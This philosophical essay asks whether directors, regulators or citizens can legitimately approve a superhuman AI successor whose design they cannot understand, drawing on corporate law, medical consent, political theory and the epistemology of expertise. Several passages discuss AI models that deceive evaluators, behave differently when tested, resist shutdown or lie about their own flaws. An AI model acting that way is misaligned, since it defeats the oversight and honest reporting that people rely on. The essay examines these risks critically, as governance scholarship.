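Trans Union's directors also argued that the shareholders had cured the board's failure by approving the merger. Holders of 69.9% of the shares had voted for it, and 7.25% against. Both sides accepted that an informed vote could have this effect, but Horsey found that the board had not disclosed all the material facts. The board had written to shareholders about the company's "inherent" value without admitting that it had no proper basis for estimating that value.

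The shareholders needed to know about the board's ignorance. If the AI company put its successor to a shareholder vote, it would have to disclose the admission on page 31 and, if that was true, that the directors had found no other way to check the design.

A shareholder vote that meets the conditions has considerable legal force. In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC*, shareholders had approved the investment firm KKR's purchase of a related company, and some then sued for damages. Chief Justice Strine (2015) held that the approval of "a fully informed, uncoerced majority of the disinterested stockholders" triggers the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Approval does not have this effect in deals that call for the stricter "entire fairness" review, such as a merger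 with a controlling shareholder. Where it does, a court can dismiss a claim early even if the board was not independent, unless the shareholders have a valid complaint about disclosure or about waste of the company's assets (Morris James, 2015).

"Fully informed" describes what the company disclosed, and nobody tests whether the shareholders understood it. A pension fund manager's vote counts the same whether she read only the first page of the disclosure or all forty. The other two conditions, that voters be disinterested and uncoerced, have more to do with freedom than knowledge. Executives who would receive a bonus for launching the successor might not count as disinterested, and a vote might count as coerced if management threatened to punish shareholders for refusing.

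### What doctors have to disclose

Medicine is a closer test of what understanding means, because patients agree to have things done to their own bodies. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her consultant did not mention this because she thought the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small and expected women who heard about it to ask for a caesarean. Her son's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

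In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Earlier English law had largely judged disclosure by what responsible doctors thought proper. Lords Kerr and Reed added that doctors do not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" she cannot be expected to grasp. A patient may also choose not to hear about the risks. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court held that doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable.

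By this standard, thirty pages of technical diagrams would do little to inform the nine directors. They would need to know the serious ways the successor might fail, how likely the researchers think each one is, and what would happen if the company waited or built something less capable. If the head of research left out a risk because he expected the board to reject the plan if it knew, he would be doing what Montgomery's consultant did. If he could not give a probability for a risk, he could still tell the board that.

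### Consent as a waiver

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill think accounts of informed consent often ask for too much information. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they argue that consent is a way of waiving specific claims that people otherwise have against each other. Everyone has a claim not to be cut open. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out waives that claim for this operation, but she keeps her claim to competent surgery and has not agreed to lose a kidney.

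A patient needs to understand what she is permitting, but not everything about it. Manson and O'Neill point out that no consent could be fully specific, since one can always describe an operation in more detail. She needs an honest and intelligible account of what the surgeon proposes to do, and the obligations that her consent does not waive still apply.

This undermines premise 3, because a director could know which rule she was setting aside without knowing how the successor worked. But agreement to "a successor" might permit almost anything a superhuman system could do, so it is hardly a specific waiver. That problem has little to do with understanding. The directors could narrow the waiver by approving training and internal testing but not release. Even then, they can waive only their own rights or the company's.

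### Whether refusing takes less understanding

Doctors also have to judge whether a patient can make a decision at all. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the worse a patient's choice is expected to turn out compared with the alternatives, the better she must understand and reason about it before others have to respect it. A feverish patient with bacterial meningitis might be competent to accept antibiotics, which will probably save her life, but not to refuse them.

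Mark Wicclair objected to making the standard depend on risk in "Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk" (1991). Accepting and refusing antibiotics involve the same facts, so it is hard to see how a patient could understand them well enough for one answer and not the other. Critics also worry that a stricter test for refusals lets doctors overrule patients who disagree with them. Brock replied that a competence test has to consider the stakes because it must balance a patient's welfare against her freedom to decide. Brock is right that the stakes should affect how carefully a doctor checks, but it is less clear that they should change how much the patient has to understand.

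For a successor, the asymmetry would probably be reversed. Approval could lead to catastrophe, while refusal would usually leave things much as they are, so the nine directors might understand enough to refuse but not to approve. A chief executive could reply that a less careful rival will build the system first, or that delay will cause deaths that new medicines could have prevented. He would then demand more understanding from directors who wanted to refuse. Wicclair's complaint is strong here, because whoever decides which option is riskier also decides whose vote needs the better justification.

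When a patient lacks capacity, a relative, doctor or judge can decide for her. But if no person can understand the design, nobody who replaced the directors would understand it better. Only AI systems might, and the directors would need some reason to trust them.

Being well informed may not be enough either, if the adviser is good at influencing people. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) that people may be unable to make a meaningful decision about a social robot even when they know what it is, because lifelike behaviour triggers social instincts. In one experiment they describe, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. They focus mainly on physical robots, which they think affect people more strongly than characters on a screen do. Still, a board would have reason to be careful about letting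 the current model make the case for its successor.

### Yampolskiy's objection

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says in the magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings* that companies are "running an experiment on 8 billion people", and he doubts that anyone consented to it. He also says that nobody can meaningfully explain a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Even if someone could, people would not be able to comprehend the explanation, because "the explanation is the model itself". The article does not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest that humanity has not consented to advanced AI and cannot do so.

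The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, is the standard most favourable to this argument. It requires a research subject to have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of an experiment, including its purpose, methods and reasonably expected hazards, to make an enlightened decision. Yet volunteers can join a drug's first human trial although nobody knows exactly what the drug will do to them. They understand what the researchers will do and what remains unknown. Surgical patients likewise consent to general anaesthesia although scientists still disagree about how it causes unconsciousness.

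None of these standards requires people to understand every part of a mechanism, so the trillion parameters do not by themselves rule out consent. An incomplete explanation can also be useful, as when a cardiologist explains a blocked artery but leaves out nearly everything else about the heart. Yampolskiy could answer that a short explanation of a deceptive system might leave out the one part that matters without anyone knowing.

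His better argument is that people will be unable to predict how such systems react. Anaesthetists can tell a patient how often people die under anaesthetic because they have records of many operations. The company might be unable to estimate even roughly how likely a first superhuman successor was to cause a disaster. The directors could knowingly accept that uncertainty, as the buyer of the chandelier did, but they would not know how large the risk was. Trial volunteers are also protected by earlier tests on animals, small first doses and an ethics committee that can refuse permission.

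The objection that nobody asked the 8 billion people depends on premise 1, not on whether anyone understands the design. Yampolskiy says that a wiser humanity would impose a moratorium until it had worked out how to build such systems safely, if that is possible. A system could be safe even if nobody understood it or had agreed to it, so he seems more worried about danger than about consent.

### Where the analogy fails

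Agency law determines which of several people has to bear a loss. Lawyers did not develop these rules to settle who may govern. If the chandelier needs rewiring, the buyer pays because he took the chance. But if it falls on a visitor, nobody would say the visitor had accepted the risk just because the buyer did.

Even in corporate law, an uninformed approval has milder consequences than the argument about successors implies. The parties in the Trans Union case accepted that the board's failure made its act voidable, so a court could set it aside but an informed shareholder vote could validate it. The merger went through, and the case settled for about $23.5 million. In 1986 the Delaware legislature let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. Money can compensate shareholders for a low sale price, but it would be a poor remedy for a successor that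 nobody could control.

Medical consent also covers only the person who gives it. Montgomery's doctor owed her the facts because she was entitled to decide about her own treatment, but she could not have accepted a risk for everyone else on the ward. Similarly, Corwin gives a shareholder vote legal force in shareholders' disputes with their own directors, but it has no bearing on people who hold no shares. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between those who hold power and those subject to it, so even a flawless vote by the nine directors would settle matters only between the company's managers and its owners.

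A regulator resembles a director more closely than a patient, because it decides for others and should not be free to choose ignorance. It is reasonable to expect a regulator to ask where the numbers came from, take the time available and rely only on advisers whose opinions have a sound basis. But corporate law can hold directors to these standards because it already treats them as entitled to decide for the company. The cases leave open whether a regulator is entitled to decide for everyone a successor might affect.

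## Leaving the means to experts and keeping the choice of aims

Millions of voters cannot spend a month on one decision, as a board of nine can, and few would read even a 40-page summary. If premise 3 requires every voter to understand a successor's design, no public vote on that design could be legitimate. By the same standard, hardly any vote on vaccines or nuclear power has been legitimate either.

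The premise that a ratifier must understand what it is approving could mean understanding the successor's design, its aims (what it is supposed to do and for whom), the evidence that it will do this, or the stakes (what people gain if it does and lose if it does not). Someone boarding an aeroplane usually understands the aim and the stakes, has a rough idea of the evidence, and knows almost nothing about the engines.

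### Christiano's division of labour

In "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens" (2012), Thomas Christiano divides political work in a similar way. Citizens choose the aims of their society and decide how to trade them off against each other. Experts, officials and politicians work out the means. An economist may know more than other people about what causes inflation, but not about how much they should mind it. People who choose the aims still control the direction their society takes, even if others decide how to achieve those aims.

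The villagers below the dam could say that they want cheaper electricity and will give up the lower meadows for it, but not the churchyard. The engineers would then decide where to put the wall and how thick to make it.

This arrangement gives citizens control only if the experts pursue the citizens' aims, and people who cannot follow the means cannot check this directly. Christiano's answer relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps. A voter may not understand an economist's model, but a ministry official with an economics degree understands most of it. The minister understands the official, and journalists or trade unions with economists of their own can question the minister. Expert opinion also limits which policies are viable, because even though experts often disagree, a politician will struggle to defend a policy based on a theory that hardly any of them accept.

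The official can catch some of the economist's mistakes because she knows nearly as much economics. If an earlier model designed the successor and no researcher can follow the design, nobody can catch the model's mistakes in this way, and the chain would break at the top. Researchers might still understand the tests, though, and the chain could then start from that evidence instead of the design.

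### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

A well-known proposal for governing superhuman AI divides the work in much the same way. In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which they signed, defines this as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and be able to control it, and when there is "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

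Scientists would judge whether the means are safe, and the public would judge whether it wants the result. Neither could lift the prohibition alone. But the public would have a smaller role than Christiano gives it, because it could only accept or reject the result as a whole. Someone who would accept widespread job losses in return for new medicines, but not any loss of political control, could not express those conditions.

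The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that people can do so safely and control the result, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 64% figure is more informative, because it suggests that many people are willing to leave the question of safety to scientists. The 5% figure does not support the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", since a person can want regulation without opposing the race.

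The statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus or when public support is strong enough. Its critics have mostly complained more broadly that it does not explain how a prohibition would work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* attributes this objection to the policy analyst Dean Ball, among others. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of the argument that followed. The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement against Ball by arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then draw up plans. Ball answered that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Tegmark pointed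 out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Tegmark's comparison defends announcing an aim without a plan well. But the two conditions also determine when the prohibition ends, so whoever can declare them met has a great deal of power. A company could count its own scientists towards the consensus and commission a poll in a week of good news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it.

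The opposite worry is that nobody could ever declare the conditions met. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that part of the public may always object on principle, as with nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which would make the prohibition effectively permanent. That goes too far, because strong buy-in does not require unanimity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That makes it sound more like licensing medicines. Tegmark and Ball later debated the statement in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which also covered the limits of regulating AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs.

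### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The FDA approved lithium for treating mania in 1970. Trials had shown that it calmed manic patients better than a placebo, but nobody knew why, and scientists still disagree about how it works. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not to explain how. When researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it, even if nobody understands the mechanism.

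In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses the examples of lithium and aspirin to argue that in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. Lazar (2022), in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", answers this kind of argument by saying he thinks the medical case is special. Researchers can measure how well a treatment works, and patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. Algorithms that exercise power over people often lack these features. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts he will be rearrested, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

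Lithium had other advantages too, and a successor would share only some of them.

| What made it reasonable to approve lithium | How a superhuman successor compares |
|---|---|
| Trials compared patients who took it with similar patients who did not. | Evaluators can test the model thousands of times, but they have no second society without it for comparison. |
| It acts the same way inside a trial as outside. | A model might recognise a test and behave differently. |
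| Relatively few patients took it before many did. | A company could release a model in stages, provided that early failures stayed small. |
| Doctors measure its level in the blood and can stop treatment. | Operators could monitor the model and switch it off, unless it could prevent them. |
| Doctors mostly want what their patients want. | The company also wants revenue and a lead over its rivals. |
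| Patients can usually refuse it. | Most people whom the model affects could not. |

Deception is the most serious difference, because it would also make the staged release and the monitoring less reliable. But a successor that only predicted the shapes of proteins could have nearly all of lithium's advantages, since chemists could check its predictions in a laboratory, and people could approve it without understanding its design. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, though something like it may hold for a system that could mislead the people testing it.

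### Value choices inside technical ones

Trials do not remove the need for value judgements. Long-term use of lithium can damage the kidneys, so someone had to decide how much damage was acceptable in return for a steadier mood. Regulators can see that trade-off and debate it openly, but other value judgements are harder to spot because they look like technical work.

In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide how much evidence is enough. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. One of her examples is a study that Dow Chemical scientists published in 1978 of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and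 once for the paper industry, and the groups disagreed about how many of the rats had cancer. Some slides were borderline. A pathologist who calls such a slide cancerous risks causing needless regulation, while one who calls it harmless risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1956 that scientists could avoid such judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. This does not entirely work in Douglas's example, because the pathologists had to classify the slides before anyone could calculate a probability from them.

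AI evaluators face the same problem when it is unclear whether a transcript shows a model deceiving someone. Suppose they test a successor 1,000 times and find 20 clear deceptions and 60 doubtful ones. They could report a deception rate of 2% or 8%, depending on whether they count the doubtful ones. If the public has decided that the successor must deceive people in fewer than 5% of tests, that choice determines whether it passes.

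Christiano's citizens could respond by setting a rule for doubtful cases, such as counting all of them as deception. That would work for one known choice, but Lazar says that designing a computational system involves "innumerable subtle value judgements", which people will miss if they look only at the system's output. He thinks those in charge must disclose these judgements so that others can object. An earlier model might have made many of them when designing its successor, and the company's own staff might not know there were any to make.

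### Two successors that pass the same tests

Suppose a legislature lets a company release a successor to its current AI model if the successor scores at least 98% on being honest with people and at least 98% on not harming them. The current model designs two candidates, A and B, and evaluators test both on the same 10,000 conversations. In 9,900 of them, the truth harms nobody, and both candidates tell it. In the other 100, the truth would hurt someone. For example, a widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called an ambulance an hour earlier, and her medical records suggest that she would have. A gently tells him so, while B tells him that it would have made no difference.

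If the candidates handle all 100 conversations this way, A scores 100% for honesty and 99% for avoiding harm, and B scores the reverse, so both pass easily. But if the successor has 100 million conversations a day in the same proportions, the company's choice between A and B will affect a million of them. This is a choice between aims, which the legislature has left to the company without noticing. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to make that choice for everybody else.

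Voters could still make the choice themselves. They can have a view about the widower without understanding how either AI system is designed, but someone has to show them the 100 conversations instead of two scores. So far, the example is a reason to present evidence differently, which Christiano could accept.

But B's habit could also make the evidence unreliable. Suppose an inspector asks B whether it knows of a flaw in itself, and B expects a truthful answer to cause a panic. It might lie to her for the same reason it lied to the widower. Many voters who preferred B's kindness would change their minds if they knew this. They would need someone to tell them how a model's behaviour in one setting might carry over to another. That is a technical question, and for a superhuman successor, perhaps nobody could answer it with confidence.

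### Options that people have no concepts for

Honesty and harm are at least familiar ideas. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have thought of, and that human concepts would fit those options badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

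In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants in order to kill more. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In another, the humans may only do things that ants would recognise. They steer ants with a fungal infection away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die. In a third, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that understood space travel would have to be very different creatures.

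This is a deeper problem for Christiano than the one the two candidates posed. If people's aims do not distinguish between the options that matter, choosing the aims no longer gives them much control. The council claims to interpret what the ants want, but in practice it chooses for them.

Conitzer's argument is about AI that surpasses people roughly as people surpass ants, and he says that many researchers may have something more modest in mind. He describes, as one possibility, an AI that understands every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that progress would stop there, but a successor could be superhuman and still leave people able to contribute in this way.

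Unlike ants, people can anticipate that their concepts might prove inadequate and plan for it. A legislature could allow a successor to take only actions that people recognise. Conitzer's memoir of the fungus shows what people could lose under such a rule, though he also thinks some might accept the loss. Although the rule would be hard to explain to someone dying of a disease, it may be the best option for legitimacy, because people who turn down a cure they cannot understand have at least made the decision themselves.

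### What Lazar thinks people must be able to tell

Lazar begins with what people need to know about those who govern them. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Because power over others threatens their liberty, their equality with the powerful and their control over their shared life, even when its holder means well, he requires proper procedures and authority as well as good ends. He uses "legitimacy" for the procedures alone, whereas standing to decide for others, in the sense used so far, also requires authority.

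Proper procedures limit power in advance, guide its use and let people hold those who use it to account afterwards. People cannot hold officials to account for breaking rules if they cannot tell whether the officials broke them. Like Christiano, Lazar thinks that people must be able to see that others treat them as equals.

In Lazar's view, authority comes from democratic authorisation, which resembles consent. Authorisation is doubtful if people do not know what they are authorising, and they cannot withdraw it if they do not know that it exists. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to choose 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. Unlike the man in the reflective vest at the village fair, he really has the job, but he cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town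 has tried to give him authority and failed.

He derives a publicity requirement from this. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions when asked, though they do not have to explain every one. They owe this more to the political community as a whole than to the person a decision affects. Elected representatives can hear secrets on the public's behalf, as they do with military matters.

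The explanation has to cover which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the facts would reverse its decision. It should also identify the people responsible and trace their authority back to the public. Lazar says it does not require a detailed technical account of how an inscrutable model works. One of his examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. A class action revealed that it relied on averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. People needed to know that rule to object to it, but they did not need to understand every line of code.

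On this account, premise 3 requires the wrong kind of understanding. A regulator could approve a successor without understanding its design and still publish the tests it used, the pass marks it set, its reasons for them and the law that gave it the power to decide. But it could not fully explain an incomprehensible successor, and it might be unable to say whether the successor did the right things for the right reasons. And if the current model had chosen B's way of dealing with the widower, responsibility would trace back to a machine that nobody had authorised to make that choice.

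The requirement applies only to power that someone uses to govern. Like Raz's thesis, it therefore more clearly covers a regulator that licenses a model, or a successor that decided who received welfare benefits, than a company that trains a model in its own data centre.

Lazar also thinks that legitimacy comes in degrees. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community that relies on models even scientists cannot understand governs itself less than it otherwise would, but it still governs itself to some degree. This conflicts with the argument that approval without understanding is void, since on that argument an approval either counts or does not. If Lazar is right, the public's approval of a successor that it only partly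 understands could be defective and still have some value.

### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

The philosopher John Danaher argued in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) that government by algorithm threatens legitimacy because people cannot follow how it reaches its decisions. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a paper from the London School of Economics, Volkov replies that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only when it leads to further wrongs, in which the government violates people's rights or fails in its obligations to them.

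Suppose a housing office uses an opaque program to rank applicants for flats. An applicant who comes last cannot find out why, so she has no way to appeal. On Volkov's view, the program's opacity matters because of its effects on her, in this case the loss of an appeal. If a panel of people reconsidered her application afresh and gave her reasons, the opacity might no longer make the office's decision illegitimate. Lazar would also want the applicant's neighbours to be able to tell whether the program favours the councillors' friends, even if it never does. In most real cases the two views would lead to similar demands, because an office that cannot explain its decisions usually cannot offer a fair appeal either.

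Volkov also thinks that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the way that human rulers are, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. He concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate. His claim also would not excuse the people who approve a successor. A regulator owes the public an honest account of the risks, even if its information comes from a machine that has no obligations to anyone.

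If Volkov is right, a company has to show that nobody loses anything they are owed because the successor's design is incomprehensible. It need not show that the public understands the design. The housing office could meet this requirement by offering a proper appeal. Meeting it would be much harder for a company whose successor might deceive its evaluators, because the public could lack an honest account of the risks even if everyone at the company told the truth as they knew it.

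## How non-experts can judge advice they cannot follow

Boards, regulators and the public might understand the evidence about a superhuman successor even if Premise 4 is true and none of them can understand its design.

Suppose a woman who cannot tell red from green has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims they differ in colour. She holds them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, she has excellent evidence that the colours differ, though she still cannot see the difference.

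Computer scientists call a procedure of this kind an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines when people could check what a language model tells them in a similar way, without seeing how the model works. One difficulty is that the model's answers can influence what a person asks next, so any guarantee has to hold however the conversation goes. Another is that the woman can mark every answer because she knows whether she swapped the balls, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a superhuman successor is safe. A ratifier will therefore often have to judge its advisers instead.

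Deference means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own. It is blind if the person deferring cannot check whether the adviser deserves it.

### Believing that someone else has good reasons

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can rationally believe something without evidence for it if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig believed relativity was correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and thought he might never be able to follow the proof. He pointed out that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

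Hardwig thought that a layperson cannot rationally overrule someone she accepts as an expert. She can raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are any good. She may refuse to defer if the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. He noted that such personal objections matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. If the experts disagree, he thought she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some basis other than reason.

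Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years between them just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig suggested that perhaps the group knew the result but no individual member did. So if a thousand engineers designed a successor and each understood one part of it, the directors of an AI company could rely on them much as physicists rely on each other.

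But Hardwig also held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Each part of the physics experiment had such a person. If the current model designed the successor and no researcher could follow its reasoning, the chain would run from the directors to the head of research and end with the model. Hardwig's argument doesn't require an expert to be human. The weak link is between the head of research and the model, because he would need good reasons to think the model's reasons were good. Hardwig checked experts by asking other experts, and here the only other experts might be more models.

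### Two advisers who disagree

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of this kind of reliance as blind. He asked how a novice could justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree, and listed five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what people qualified to judge think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
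4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Suppose the nine directors have two advisers on the successor. The current model recommends approval, and an outside auditor recommends refusal.

The directors could start by examining the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. "The successor's goals will remain stable" is esoteric. "The successor ignored 3 of 50 orders to shut down" is exoteric, because a director could watch the recordings. Most of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, and a novice also has trouble telling how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

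She can still observe how the argument goes. If the auditor answers every point the model makes, but the model doesn't answer the auditor's, that is some sign that the auditor knows more. Goldman thought quick, smooth replies might also be a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. They are hardly a sign at all in an AI adviser, because language models reply quickly and smoothly about almost anything, including things they get wrong.

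### What a second opinion is worth

The directors might also ask for more reviews. Goldman warned against simply counting how many experts agree, because a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He used probabilities to prove the more general point that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have been just as likely to agree had the first been wrong.

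Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposed successors, 100 have a serious flaw, so that the chance of a flaw before any review is 10%. A review passes 20% of the flawed systems and 95% of the sound ones. That means 20 flawed systems and 855 sound ones pass, and the chance that a system has a flaw after passing is

0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.023, or 2.3%.

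A second reviewer of the same quality examines the 875 systems that passed. If the two reviewers are independent, meaning the second is no more likely to miss a flaw because the first missed it, about 4 flawed systems and 812 sound ones pass again. The chance that a system which passed both reviews is flawed falls to 0.5%. But if the second reviewer reads the first report and copies its verdict, the chance remains at 2.3%, even though the directors now have two approvals.

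Most real reviewers would fall between these extremes. If the second reviewer caught only 6 of the 20 flawed systems that the first missed, the chance of a flaw would be about 1.7%.

A reviewer with the same blind spots as the system is much less useful. Suppose the company uses another of its own models, trained on much the same data, and this reviewer passes 90% of flawed systems and 95% of sound ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.5%, though the report could be just as long and confident as one from a good reviewer. If flawed systems could also deceive the reviewer, by detecting the review and behaving so well that 99% of them passed, a pass would slightly raise the chance of a flaw, from 10% to 10.4%.

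The directors can follow this arithmetic without knowing anything about the successor's design, but they need to know how often the reviewer misses flaws. The company could find out by giving the reviewer a mix of sound models and deliberately flawed ones, then counting how many of the flawed ones it catches. The directors could understand the result even if they couldn't follow the reviewer's work. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and a superhuman successor might have others.

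### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award degrees and licences to people who have learned what those experts consider essential. An AI adviser has no degree, and its test scores often come from the company that made it. An auditor could have a licence, but a licence to audit superhuman systems would be weak evidence of skill if nobody who issued it knew how to find flaws in those systems.

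An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The directors should therefore ask who pays the auditor and whether it would lose future work by writing a harsh report. Similarly, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research they lead, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

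An AI adviser's interests are harder to work out. It has no salary or shares, but training might have made it favour its developer's plans, or given it aims of its own that a particular successor would serve. The directors cannot look these up as they could an auditor's clients. Goldman also worried about biases that affect a whole field, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will hear the same bias again. AI models trained on similar data by similar methods might well share biases.

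Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Astronomers who keep getting such predictions right must know something other people do not. A car owner can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the car starts.

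The current model could build such a record. Before each test of a smaller system, it could predict what would go wrong, and the directors could count how often it was right. In Joseph Raz's example, a ship's captain judges a harbour pilot in much the same way. But a model might be honest only about things that people can check. A long record of correct predictions would not rule that out, and a disaster might be the first test of some of its predictions about a superhuman successor.

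Goldman also thought that people trained by a proven expert are probably experts themselves. This reasoning does not extend well to a successor designed by a proven model. A good teacher passes on knowledge she already has, whereas the successor is supposed to do things its designer cannot.

Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and accepted that jurors, for example, can rarely look up a witness's record. Hardwig was more pessimistic, and thought a layperson's questions might expose at most a few obvious frauds. Planted flaws and recorded predictions would give directors better evidence than a juror usually has, but only if the directors arranged for them before they needed the advice.

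### Whether citizens can judge whom to trust

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that policies can be democratically legitimate even when citizens cannot assess the science behind them. In her view, it is enough that citizens can reliably judge which scientists to trust and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

She thinks laypeople should check an adviser's expertise, honesty and responsibility. She ranks expertise from people without scientific training up to the leaders of the relevant field. An adviser's honesty is in doubt if they take money from an interested party, pick out convenient data or misrepresent opponents. She uses "responsibility" to mean answering to other experts. Scientists fail this test if they refuse to share data for no good reason, or keep repeating a claim without responding to those who have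 refuted it.

In one of her examples, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils of species in transition. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that begins with a four-legged animal and ends with modern whales. The denier simply repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this does not answer the palaeontologist. But if the denier had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the same listener could not have faulted him in this way.

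Anderson argued that anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply her criteria to climate change. A reader who started from Wikipedia would soon find a 2004 survey of scientific papers, in which 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans were changing the climate, 25% took no position, and none rejected the idea. Many Americans still doubted it. Anderson blamed irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient for their values. So the public may be able to judge experts well and still fail to do it.

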